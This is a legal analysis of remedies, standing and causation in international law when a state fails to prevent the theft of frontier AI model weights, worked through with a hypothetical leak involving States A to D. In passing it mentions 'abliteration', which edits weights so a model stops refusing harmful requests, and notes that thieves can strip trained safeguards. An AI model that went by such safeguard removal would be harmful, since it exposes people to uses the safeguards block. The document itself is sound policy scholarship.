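# Remedies and forums when a state fails to keep AI model weights secure

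## The duty, the breach and an example

Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaches a treaty or a customary rule must stop any continuing breach and make good the injury. Other states may press it to do so, sometimes in court. These rules would apply to a weight-security duty, meaning a state's obligation under international law to prevent the theft or leakage of frontier AI model weights (the weights of the most capable models of their time) from companies and other actors under its jurisdiction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. The remedies therefore matter most against the states that are hardest to compel.

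### Model weights and why a leak is hard to undo

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions, and together they determine how it behaves. For security purposes, weights are just data. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission.

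A thief who steals model weights takes a copy, so the developer's model keeps running as before and the theft may go unnoticed for some time. Meanwhile the thief can make more copies, and deleting one gives no assurance about the rest. Kurosaki (2026) writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that weights that have left a developer's control "cannot be recalled". The thief can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse a request or close an account, but neither step affects a copy on someone else's machines.

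Kurosaki, an international lawyer at Tohoku University, compares this with the 2015 theft of background-investigation records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. At the time, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency dismissed that theft as honourable espionage. Kurosaki argues that the stolen records were information about American capability, whereas weights are the capability itself, so a state that loses its weights loses the capability. That conclusion goes a little too far, since the owner keeps a working model and loses only exclusive possession of it. This can still be a heavy loss, which *AI Security Priorities* puts at potentially years of technological advantage if the thief is a key adversary.

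The same agenda ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes special hardware to keep weights in custody, though it says this would not be a complete solution. A state could therefore hardly promise that weights will never leak. A more realistic duty is due diligence, which requires a state to make its best reasonable efforts to prevent a harm but not to guarantee the result.

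### The rule that sets the duty and the rules on its breach

International law has separate rules for what a state must do and what happens if it fails to do it. Primary rules set out the conduct required of a state, such as keeping weights secure, not damaging a neighbour's river or protecting an embassy. Secondary rules determine when conduct counts as the state's own, what the state owes after a breach and who may complain. These secondary rules are the same whichever obligation the state broke.

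Remedies could therefore be available for breach of an AI treaty even if the treaty doesn't mention them. The textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains that breach of any primary obligation triggers the secondary rules, whether or not the obligation has its own system of remedies. Negotiators may write their own system, which will usually prevail where it conflicts with the general rules.

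However, they need to make that intention clear. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court (the ICJ, which hears disputes between states) found no discernible intention in the Paris Agreement on climate change to displace the general rules. The agreement has its own compliance committee and an article on loss and damage, and when the parties adopted it in 2015 they recorded that this article gives no basis for liability or compensation. But the committee cannot settle disputes or provide remedies, and several states had declared on joining the climate treaties that the ordinary law of responsibility continued to apply. Governments that wanted an AI treaty without exposure to claims would have to write the exclusion into it explicitly.

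An advisory opinion answers a question from a UN body. It does not bind states, but it carries legal authority. The General Assembly backed this one in a resolution on 20 May 2026, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026).

The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's expert body for developing international law, set out the standard statement of the secondary rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers usually call the ILC Articles. Under Article 1, a state bears international responsibility for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Such an act is an act or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Under the Commission's commentary, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally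 Wrongful Acts, with comments*, the inquiry begins with what the obligation required and then turns to the general conditions for a wrongful act. Omissions count as much as actions, which matters here because a state's failure to keep weights secure will usually be an omission.

The ILC Articles are not a treaty, and no state has ratified them. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025) records that the Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, but left open the question of their future adoption, which is still unresolved. The Assembly's legal committee set up a working group in October 2025 to examine again whether to turn the Articles into a convention, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* pages on that session, and the Assembly adopted its latest resolution on the subject that December. Governments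 differ on the way forward. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, noted that some states favour a diplomatic conference. Thornton still called the text "draft articles", but credited it with two decades of useful guidance. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) describes the text as one of the Commission's most important achievements.

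Courts' use of the Articles matters more than the stalled question of whether to turn them into a convention. The UN keeps a compilation of international decisions that refer to them. In the climate opinion, the ICJ cited them repeatedly and described the rules on state responsibility as "well-established" customary law. Customary law arises from general practice that states follow as a matter of legal obligation, and it binds even states that never signed a treaty. The customary status of particular articles can still be disputed, especially those on what states other than the direct victim may do.

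### Why a state can answer for a private company's leak

Frontier developers are mostly private companies, which are not organs of the state. If thieves stole the weights of a country's leading developer, the government might argue that it leaked nothing itself and that the thieves are to blame. Some participants in the climate proceedings argued similarly that private actors produce emissions and that private conduct is not attributable to states.

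The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 428 of the climate opinion because the breach is the state's own failure to regulate. States must regulate private actors with due diligence, and a state that fails to do so is responsible for its own action or omission, so the question of attributing the company's conduct to it does not arise. The judges relied on older cases, including the Court's 1980 judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, which held Iran responsible for failing to protect the building from the militants who stormed it. They reasoned similarly that the wrongful act in the climate context is the state's breach of its obligation to protect the climate system from emissions, rather than the emissions themselves.

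For model weights, the wrongful act would be the government's failure to require, inspect or enforce adequate security, which allowed the theft. It would be no defence that the thieves had no connection with the government, or that the company had also been careless. Another state could call the conduct a breach without having suffered a loss. The Court explained that responsibility requires a wrongful act and its attribution to a state, "whether the act causes harm or not". A state must show damage when it claims reparation for it.

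All of this presupposes a primary duty. The Court could refer to a failure to regulate emissions because it had already spent most of a long opinion identifying the obligations that called for regulation. Nobody has identified such obligations for model weights.

### Whether any state has a weight-security duty today

As of December 2026, no binding treaty appears to require states to keep model weights secure. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The rest is national regulation and voluntary company commitments, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. At their 2026 summit, the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies discussed supply chain security, incident sharing and AI infrastructure and adopted nine declarations, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits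 reveals a widening US-China divide*.

A few instruments partly address the subject. The United States created the first export control on advanced model weights under the Biden administration, with a presumption of denial for most destinations, but rescinded it in May 2025. It was a domestic rule, so no other state could have complained of its repeal. Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025, has 24 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, which undertake to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". That wording could be read to cover weights, but Pax Silica is a declaration, and Kurosaki finds that states use such instruments to assert that they are entitled to their AI assets without settling what legal remedy they have if those assets are compromised.

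Without a treaty, a claimant would have to rely on customary international law. The ICJ held in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A related customary duty requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the ICJ explained in its climate opinion how that duty works. The duty applies when there is a risk of significant harm, which depends on both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. States must then exercise due diligence, and what that requires depends on, among other things, the available science, the relevant international standards and the state's own capabilities.

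The argument could be applied to weights, since a leak of a model that can break into computer networks is foreseeable and could have severe effects. But it has two weaknesses. First, the Court was writing about the environment, and no international court has extended the duty to the security of an AI model. Second, a leak harms people abroad only when someone uses the copy, so the link between the host state's laxity and the foreign damage is longer than with smoke or river water. A tribunal might accept the extension, particularly if the host state had a specific warning, but a government planning its security policy could not count on it.

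Most of the existing legal debate about stolen weights is of little help, because its subject is the intruder and not the state that hosted the developer. That debate turns on whether breaking into another country's networks violates its sovereignty. Kurosaki describes a wide spread of positions:

- The African Union, with 55 member states, and France treat any unauthorised access as a violation.
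- Most Western states accept sovereignty as a rule, but look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Copying weights causes none of the three, since the original goes on working.
- The United Kingdom does not accept that custom contains such a rule for cyberspace yet, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem explicitly assumes that the sovereignty obligation exists and applies it to AI infrastructure and to that year's incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems. Even on the strictest view, the sovereignty violated would be that of the country where the servers stood, so a third country later attacked with the stolen model would have no claim against the host country on that basis.

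A written duty would remove much of this doubt, since a treaty can specify what conduct is required and which states it is owed to. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from technology company leaders. Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, but they say the political will for it does not yet exist.

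### The Paris Call

The most recent statement by a group of governments and companies is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and says the text remains open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with the addition of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. More importantly for this report, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

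The signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of the non-sensitive findings. They commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers undertake to build mechanisms for shutting down model operations. The call also provides for rapid alerts about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Élysée's version and the Dutch text include verification among the matters needing immediate results, but the Canadian text omits the word.

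In one passage, policy makers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify accountability for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. One stated reason is to give AI companies legal certainty. They are acknowledging that the law is unclear, but they do not make any state answerable.

The Paris Call does not address the theft of weights. The closest it comes is a sentence on "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but that sentence is about preserving the benefits of open-weight development, in which developers publish their weights on purpose. The shutdown commitment covers operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover a stolen copy. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points to the absence of shared risk limits. The Dutch government classifies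 it as a diplomatic statement, and the text provides for no ratification, no tribunal and no consequence for a signatory that breaks its commitments.

### An invented leak

In this hypothetical example, States A, B and C are parties to a fictional treaty on advanced AI that includes a duty to keep model weights secure.

- **State A** hosts a frontier developer. An inspector warns the government that the developer's protection of its weights is inadequate, and the government ignores the warning for eight months. Criminals then copy the weights.
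- **State B** suffers an attack by people using the copied model. The attack causes $400 million in damage, and State B spends another $150 million on emergency defence.
- **State C** has no measurable loss. Its only connection with the leak is that State A promised State C, too, that it would keep weights secure.
- **State D** has a copy of the weights on servers in its territory.

This example assumes that State A breached its duty. It would be difficult to determine how much care the duty required and to prove that the government failed to act on the warning, but those questions come before the question of remedies. The criminals do not act for any government, so any claim against State A must rest on its own eight months of inaction. State B can present bills for what the breach cost it, but State C has no bills to present. Another copy of the weights is in State D, where State A cannot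 lawfully send its own police to delete it.

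## What the breaching state owes, and to which states

Articles 29 to 37 of the ILC Articles set out the new obligations State A owes the other parties because it failed to protect the weights. These obligations do not depend on a complaint. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that the obligation to make reparation arises automatically, although the injured state's response may affect the form reparation takes.

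### Continued performance and closing the flaw

Under Article 29, the breach does not release State A from its weight-security duty. Even after paying State B, State A must still protect its developer's other models. The duty may still serve a purpose for the stolen model too, since a foreign intelligence service could take a copy even after a criminal gang has done so. A breach also does not end the treaty by itself. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, the ICJ held that a 1977 treaty was still in force despite continuing material breaches by both parties.

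Article 30 requires cessation, which means ending an ongoing breach. In the example, State A would have to make the developer fix the flaw that the inspector reported, or take the servers offline if the developer refused. Under the ICJ's climate opinion, a state may also have to revoke any laws and administrative measures that constitute the wrongful act. State A would therefore have to revoke any official exemption that let the developer run weak security.

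State A would have few excuses for delay. It could not argue that the repairs cost too much, because cessation has no proportionality limit. Article 32 also prevents it from relying on its domestic law, for example by claiming that its inspectors have no power over private data centres. The International Law Commission cites a 1906 dispute between Japan and the United States over California's discriminatory education policies, which ended when California revised its legislation. A federal government whose provinces regulate AI would be in a similar position.

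However, a state can demand cessation only while the breach continues and the rule is still in force. New Zealand's claim failed on the second condition in the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, named after a Greenpeace ship that French agents had sunk. France had agreed to detain two of the agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but failed to return them after they left. The three years had ended by the time the tribunal ruled, so it refused to order France to send them back.

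A treaty covering only "frontier" models could create the same difficulty. A model at the frontier when thieves copied it may have fallen well behind by the time anyone decides a claim, and the duty to protect it would have lapsed. State A would still owe reparation for what happened while the duty was in force, but no state could demand better protection for that model. The treaty could avoid this by protecting each model for a fixed number of years, or for as long as it has certain dangerous capabilities.

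### Guarantees against another leak

Article 30 also requires assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, but only "if circumstances so require". An assurance is usually a verbal promise, whereas a guarantee involves more, such as preventive measures. A state tends to ask for either when restoring the earlier situation would not protect it well enough. After repeated demonstrations against the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, President Johnson insisted that regret and compensation were no substitute for adequate protection.

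State B would have a good case for guarantees, because State A ignored a specific warning for eight months. Fixing one flaw would not correct the government's failure to act on its own inspectors' reports. State B might ask for a legal deadline for responding to such reports, and for regular audits by outside experts.

The injured state would probably get the deadline more easily than the auditors. In *LaGrand*, Germany sought guarantees after the United States failed to notify detained German nationals of their consular rights. The United States described the steps it was taking to comply in future, and the ICJ accepted this commitment as a sufficient general assurance. The Court also required the United States to review certain convictions if it failed again, but let it choose how. State A could likewise offer its own security programme and argue that foreign auditors inside its leading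 AI company would themselves be a security risk.

A tribunal can sometimes prescribe measures that a private company must adopt. The tribunal in the *Trail Smelter* arbitration did this for a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged land in the United States. The case is a useful precedent, though the two governments had asked the tribunal to say what the smelter should do.

Writing the audits into the treaty is safer. Verfassungsblog's *A Panoply of Consequences?* (2025) criticises the ICJ for treating remedies abstractly in its climate opinion, and notes that Vice-President Sebutinde wanted the Court to specify measures such as technology transfer and rebuilding infrastructure. Courts may be reluctant to specify measures that the states themselves have not agreed on. Negotiators of an AI treaty could agree in advance that a serious leak triggers an outside audit, who the auditors are, and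 what they may see.

### Why full restitution usually fails

Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury. The standard comes from a 1928 case about a factory at Chorzów, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Under Article 34, reparation can take the form of restitution, compensation, satisfaction or a combination of them.

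Restitution has priority in principle. It means re-establishing the situation that existed before the breach. A state that has seized a ship can simply return it, but with stolen weights there is nothing to return, because the developer still has them and State B never did. Before the theft, no outsider had a copy, so to restore that situation State A would have to get every copy held by outsiders deleted.

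Article 35 does not require restitution that is materially impossible, or that would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of having it instead of compensation. Legal and practical difficulties are not enough to make it impossible, and the responsible state may have to make special efforts to overcome them. How much State A owes therefore depends on how far the copies have spread:

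- **One known copy.** If the only copy is on servers in State D, deletion is difficult but possible. State A can supply the technical details that identify the files and ask State D's authorities to seize them. State D is not a party to the treaty, so it has no treaty duty to agree.
- **A few copies among criminals.** State A can pursue the ones it finds, but nobody can show that it has found them all.
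- **Public release.** Once the weights are on file-sharing networks, full restitution is impossible in practice.

Innocent buyers of the weights could complicate their return. An arbitrator declined to order the return of forests in Central Rhodopia, partly because third parties had since acquired rights to them. The International Law Commission says that the effect of third-party rights depends on the circumstances, including whether the third party acted in good faith and without notice of the claim. Someone who bought the weights of a famous closed model from an anonymous seller would struggle to show good faith and lack of notice.

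Even when full restitution is impossible, State A owes the part that is possible, because Article 35 requires restitution "to the extent that" neither exception applies. This is a legal basis for requiring State A to help find and delete copies after a public release, for instance by asking hosting companies to remove them. The exception for disproportionate burdens would limit the search at some point, since deleting one more copy of a widely available file does State B little good.

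The ICJ faced a comparable problem with environmental harm, which is often hard to reverse. In its climate opinion, the court said restitution may take the form of rebuilding damaged infrastructure or restoring ecosystems, where appropriate. By analogy, State A might help repair the computer networks that the attackers damaged in State B. The stolen model would remain in circulation, but the repairs would undo some of the resulting damage.

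### Compensation and satisfaction

Article 36 requires compensation for any financially assessable damage that restitution does not make good, including lost profits if the claimant can prove them. In the example, it would be the main remedy. State B could claim the cost of its emergency defence as well as the damage from the attack, since the rule covers reasonable spending to remedy or mitigate damage. It would have to prove that State A's inaction caused these losses and justify its figures. Compensation is not a punishment, so State A would not owe more even if its neglect was especially bad.

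Satisfaction, under Article 37, is for injury that cannot be measured in money. It can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. A court's declaration that the state acted unlawfully can serve the same purpose. The International Law Commission also mentions inquiries into the cause of an accident and disciplinary action against the people responsible. State A could publicly acknowledge that it ignored the inspector's warning and publish the findings of an inquiry into why. Before publishing, it would need to fix the flaw and remove details that could help another thief. Satisfaction must not be disproportionate or humiliating, a limit included because of past abuses by powerful states.

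A major power may find it harder to acknowledge a breach than to pay compensation, because acknowledging a breach means admitting responsibility. States have often paid compensation without admitting responsibility, as the United States did when it agreed to pay $4.5 million to those injured in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and to the families of those killed.

The sources are in some tension over whether a state without financial loss can claim reparation for itself. The Commission's commentary says there is no general requirement of material harm, because a state that breaks a promise has infringed the other state's right to performance. The climate opinion says that reparation implies damage, which the injured state must demonstrate. The two are compatible if damage includes non-material injury. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal found such an injury in France's affront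 to New Zealand's dignity and prestige, and made declarations of breach as satisfaction. Careless regulation of a software company is a lesser affront, so a claimant without financial loss might get little more than a declaration.

### When the breach begins and ends

Whether State A was already in breach during the eight months before the theft depends on how the treaty words the duty.

Under Article 14(3), a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. If the treaty requires State A to take reasonable measures to prevent theft and State A fails to take them, the breach begins on the day the criminals copy the weights. State A's carelessness before that day is not yet a breach. If the theft occurs despite due diligence, State A has not breached the obligation.

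The end of the breach is harder to identify. Under Article 14(3), the breach lasts for as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation. In *Trail Smelter*, it lasted as long as the smelter's pollution did. But a wrongful act does not continue merely because its effects do. The International Law Commission gives an example in a footnote that fits weights rather well. If a state must prevent certain information from being published, the breach will not necessarily continue after publication, since publication may defeat the whole point of the obligation.

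Weights on a public file-sharing network are close to published information, but if one gang holds a single copy, there is still some secrecy to protect. On a narrow reading, though, a duty to prevent theft ends once the theft is complete, so no state could then demand cessation with respect to the stolen copy. A treaty that also obliged State A to prevent the further spread of stolen weights would avoid that result.

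Alternatively, the treaty could make the security lapse itself the breach. The Commission's commentary on Article 31 recognises obligations of this kind, which a state breaches by failing to take precautions, even if no harm occurs. If the treaty required a government to have a serious flaw repaired within 30 days of an inspector's warning, State A would be in breach on day 31, about seven months before the theft.

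| Situation | Duty to prevent theft | Duty to meet a security standard |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is open, but nobody has copied the weights | No breach, so State A owes nothing yet | Breach; State A must close the flaw and may owe guarantees |
| Criminals copy the weights through the flaw | Breach begins; State A owes reparation | Breach continues; State A now owes reparation for the damage too |
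| State A closes the flaw, but copies are circulating | Breach probably over, unless the duty covers further spread; reparation still due | Breach over; reparation still due |

The top row matters most because it shows when other states can act. Under a duty to prevent theft, states that learned of the flaw could protest, but they could not make a formal claim until the weights had been stolen. A duty to meet a standard lets them demand repairs before a theft. State A would owe little or no compensation at that stage, since nobody has suffered damage.

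A treaty that required only "due diligence" would leave room for argument. State A could rely on Article 14(3) and say that nothing had happened yet. Its critics could reply that, in its climate opinion, the ICJ treated a failure to regulate as wrongful whether or not harm resulted. The Court did not settle when such a breach begins or ends, saying that this would require assessing the specific facts.

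Frontier developers run complicated systems, so a security standard that made every late software update a breach of international law would lead to constant disputes between governments over trivial breaches. Limiting the duty to serious flaws and allowing time for repair would prevent many of these disputes. The standard would also apply only from the treaty's entry into force because, under Article 13 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state cannot breach an obligation that does not yet bind it. An earlier flaw would count only if State A still had not fixed it once the treaty applied.

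### Which states may claim

Any state may protest a breach of international law without showing a particular interest in it. But to make a formal claim, by demanding compensation or going to a court with jurisdiction, it needs a specific entitlement under Article 42 or Article 48.

Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the responsible state owed the obligation to it individually, as a host country owes protection of an embassy to the country that sent the diplomats. State A owed its weight-security duty to all the parties at once, so State B would instead rely on the ground that the breach "specially affects" it. The International Law Commission gives the example of pollution of the high seas, which may concern every party to the law of the sea convention but particularly affects the states whose beaches it contaminates. The attack on State B's networks likewise sets State B apart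 from the other parties. As an injured state, State B may seek cessation, guarantees and reparation for itself.

State C has no comparable loss. It could try to rely on another part of Article 42, under which a breach injures every other party if it radically changes their position with respect to further performance. The Commission's examples include disarmament treaties, where each party's restraint depends on everyone else's. A treaty to halt frontier AI development, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, is similar, and State C might argue that it agreed to the halt only because State A promised to keep existing models secure.

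I doubt this would succeed for one negligent leak. The Commission wanted a narrow category, and noted that not every breach of such a treaty undermines performance by all the other parties. State C would have a stronger argument if State A had stopped enforcing security altogether, or if the stolen model let outsiders do what the treaty forbade the parties to do.

Otherwise State C would use Article 48, which allows a state that is not injured to act in a collective interest. Under paragraph 443 of the United Nations text of the climate opinion, such a state may seek cessation, guarantees of non-repetition, and reparation in the interest of the injured state or of the obligation's beneficiaries. It cannot claim reparation for itself. State C could therefore demand that State A close the flaw, accept stronger safeguards and compensate State B.

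The *Wimbledon* case of 1923, about a ship that Germany refused to let through the Kiel Canal, shows the difference. France, whose national bore the loss, sought and won damages. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration.

The claim for reparation on another state's behalf is the least settled part of Article 48. In 2001 the International Law Commission acknowledged that it involved "a measure of progressive development", meaning that it went somewhat beyond existing law. The ICJ strengthened the rule in 2025 by repeating it without that qualification. State C would still have to show that it was acting in State B's interest. State B's government decides what that interest is, so State C would have difficulty claiming money that State B did not want.

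State C's other claims depend less on State B. An injured state cannot release the responsible state from continuing obligations to a wider group by settling its own claim. For example, if State B relied on State A for its defence or computing power and accepted a quiet payment, State C could still demand that State A repair its security.

### Whether weight security protects a common interest

State C has rights under Article 48 only if State A owed the obligation it broke to a group of states that includes State C. The group must also have established the obligation mainly to protect a collective interest, over and above the states' individual interests. Lawyers call this an obligation *erga omnes partes*, or owed to all parties.

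In paragraphs 439 to 442 of the climate opinion, the ICJ found that obligations under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement meet this test. The treaties call climate change a common concern of humankind, and they protect an interest that all states share. Every party may therefore invoke another party's responsibility for breaching the main obligations to limit emissions. The Court relied on its earlier decisions, including those in The Gambia's case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention.

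There is a good argument for treating weight security similarly. No country can protect itself just by securing its own developers, because people can use a model stolen in State A to attack networks anywhere. The Commission's examples of collective obligations include regional security treaties, such as those creating nuclear-free zones. These treaties are a closer analogy for weight security than protecting the atmosphere is, since they also aim to limit the spread of something dangerous.

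The argument against letting every state bring a claim is that model weights belong to a company and are not a shared resource. The company's home state also has commercial and military reasons to keep them from other states. Governments could agree only to protect each other's companies from industrial espionage. Such an agreement would be a set of two-way promises, and a state whose companies had lost nothing would have no claim.

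Whether a state owes the duty to secure model weights to every other party probably depends on the treaty's purpose. If the parties limit dangerous AI development and secure existing models so that outsiders cannot defeat those limits, weight security protects all the parties, and the duty should count as owed to all of them. The parties could remove most of the doubt by stating in the treaty that each owes the duty to all the others and that any party may invoke a breach.

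Without a treaty, State C's position would be much weaker. The ICJ has found that states owe the international community as a whole a customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, at least where that duty protects the climate system. But the court's reasoning concerned global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Even if a tribunal extended the duty to model weights, State C would have to show that states with no loss of their own can enforce it in that context.

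### The robbed company

Under the ILC Articles, the developer's own government owes it nothing for failing to prevent the theft, even though the developer may have lost more than anyone.

The Articles deal with claims by states. Article 33(2) leaves open any rights that a person or company may have directly under international law, but those rights must come from another source, such as a human rights treaty or an investment agreement. A weight-security treaty could also give companies a right to claim, though governments would have little reason to expose themselves to suits by their own developers. Without a right from one of these sources, the company would have to rely on State A's domestic law.

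Another government cannot claim on the developer's behalf either. Diplomatic protection allows a state to claim for losses suffered by its nationals, including companies, but Article 44(a) requires such a claim to follow the rules on nationality. The developer is a State A company, so State B cannot claim for the value of the developer's lost weights, and State A can hardly bring an international claim against itself. State B can claim for its own companies whose networks the attackers damaged, so, oddly, those companies may recover their losses while the developer cannot.

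The result changes if the weights were held abroad. Suppose a State B developer rents space in a State A data centre and keeps a copy of its model there. State A ignores a warning about the building's security, and thieves copy the weights. State B can claim for its developer's loss as well as for any damage to itself. However, if the developer held the weights through a subsidiary with State A's nationality, a claim for the subsidiary's loss would face the same obstacle as before.

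State B may also have to wait before it can present the claim. The rule on local remedies usually applies to claims on behalf of nationals, and where it does, Article 44(b) requires the developer to first exhaust any available and effective remedy in State A, which could take years of litigation. Developers that store weights in several countries would therefore benefit from a treaty clause that waives this requirement, and from knowing which of their companies legally owns each copy.

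## Proving the loss and setting the compensation

To recover any of the $550 million that the attack and the emergency defence cost it, State B must prove that State A's breach caused the loss. This is usually the hardest part of a claim for failure to prevent something, because somebody else did the harm. A court can easily see the cause when a state's own soldiers burn down a factory, but when a state failed to stop arsonists, the court has to decide whether the factory would still be standing had the state done its duty, which nobody can observe.

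### The Srebrenica judgment

The ICJ's best-known ruling on this question went against the claimant. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, and Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia under the Genocide Convention. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Court held that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been an accomplice to it, but had breached its duty to prevent it. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the killers, and its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, yet they did nothing.

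The Court used different tests for the breach and for compensation. To establish the breach, Bosnia had to show only that Serbia had means that might have helped prevent the massacre and manifestly refrained from using them, not that Serbia could have stopped it. For compensation, the Court asked whether the genocide would have taken place even if Serbia had used every means it possessed. It could not conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia's compliance would have averted the killings, so it found no proven causal link and awarded no money. Bosnia received a declaration of breach as satisfaction. The judges voted 13 to 2 for this outcome.

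If a tribunal treated State A the same way, State A could admit ignoring its inspector and still pay nothing, by arguing that the thieves would have found another way in. That argument becomes more convincing as the thieves become more skilled. A careless government would therefore be safest from claims after a theft by a first-rate intelligence service, probably the kind of theft that other governments fear most.

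Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, criticises the judgment on two main grounds, the first being that it contradicts itself. The International Law Commission wrote in 1978 that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event would not have happened without its conduct. On that view, a court that finds no causal link cannot find a breach either. This objection is not entirely convincing, because a state can fail to make an effort it owed even if nobody can tell whether the effort would have worked.

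Gattini's other, stronger objection is that the Court should have tried to work out which part of the genocide's damage Serbia's inaction had caused. The Court instead asked whether Serbia's failure had caused all of it, and the answer could only be no. But a failure can be one of several causes, and even if some killing would have happened anyway, it might have happened differently.

Two features of the case also limit the judgment's relevance here. Bosnia had not asked for money for this breach, and both sides' lawyers agreed that a declaration was the appropriate remedy. The facts were also less favourable to a claimant than those in State A's case. The Bosnian Serb leaders probably decided on the killings on about 12 or 13 July and carried out most of them by 16 July, in a country where Serbia had influence but not full control. State A had eight months to act and legal authority over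 a company on its own territory.

### The causal test in later cases

The ICJ requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It used these words in the Srebrenica judgment, in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), where Costa Rica claimed compensation for damage to a wetland, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda in 2022. In the Uganda case, however, the Court added that the necessary link may vary with the rule the state broke and the nature and extent of the injury.

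That case shows how much the variation can matter. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, so it had to guard against abuses there by others, including rebel groups acting on their own account. The Court made Uganda prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from its failure to meet its obligations. Bosnia had lost on compensation because nobody could prove what would have happened otherwise, but in Ituri that uncertainty counted against Uganda. The law firm Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million* reports the Court's view that the causal link "may be readily established" in a long-standing, large-scale armed conflict.

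State B would argue that State A had similar control over its own territory and should have to prove that the thieves would have succeeded anyway. State A would reply that supervising a software company is very different from occupying a district by force. A tribunal could accept either argument.

In the climate proceedings, the Court accepted that the causal link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but found that it can still be established. It rejected both the argument by some states that climate change is too diffuse for causation to be proved and the argument by others that causation should be presumed (paragraphs 433 to 438 of the United Nations text of the opinion). The Court separated two questions. The first is whether a particular event or trend results from human-caused climate change, which science can often answer. The second is how far a particular state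 or group of states caused the resulting damage, which a claimant must prove on the facts of its case.

A claim about a leak divides in a similar way:

- **Did the attackers use the stolen model?** Investigators might find the files on a seized server, or match the attackers' tools to outputs typical of that model.
- **Did State A's failure let the thieves in?** If the developer's logs show that they came through the flaw in the inspector's report, and engineers could have closed it within weeks, State B has a strong case. If they bribed an employee who had authorised access, closing the flaw would have made no difference and the claim would probably fail.

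State A and its developer hold almost all the evidence on the second question. Bosnia had a comparable problem in its case against Serbia. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, dissenting, thought that the Court should have asked for the papers of Serbia's defence council and, if Serbia refused to disclose them, should have been more willing to rely on other evidence.

An AI treaty could address problems of proof in advance by requiring developers to keep access logs for several years and governments to give those logs to an agreed expert after a leak. It could also provide that if a government ignored a warning about a system and thieves later took weights from that system, the government's failure is presumed to have caused the theft unless the government proves otherwise. The parties would have to write this presumption into the treaty explicitly, because the Court held in the climate opinion that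 causation cannot be presumed under the general law.

### A thief, a negligent state and an attacker

Suppose State A left a security flaw unfixed, a gang copied the weights, and attackers used them against State B. The attackers may have bought their copy from the gang and had no contact with State A. State A would argue that the gang and the attackers caused the damage.

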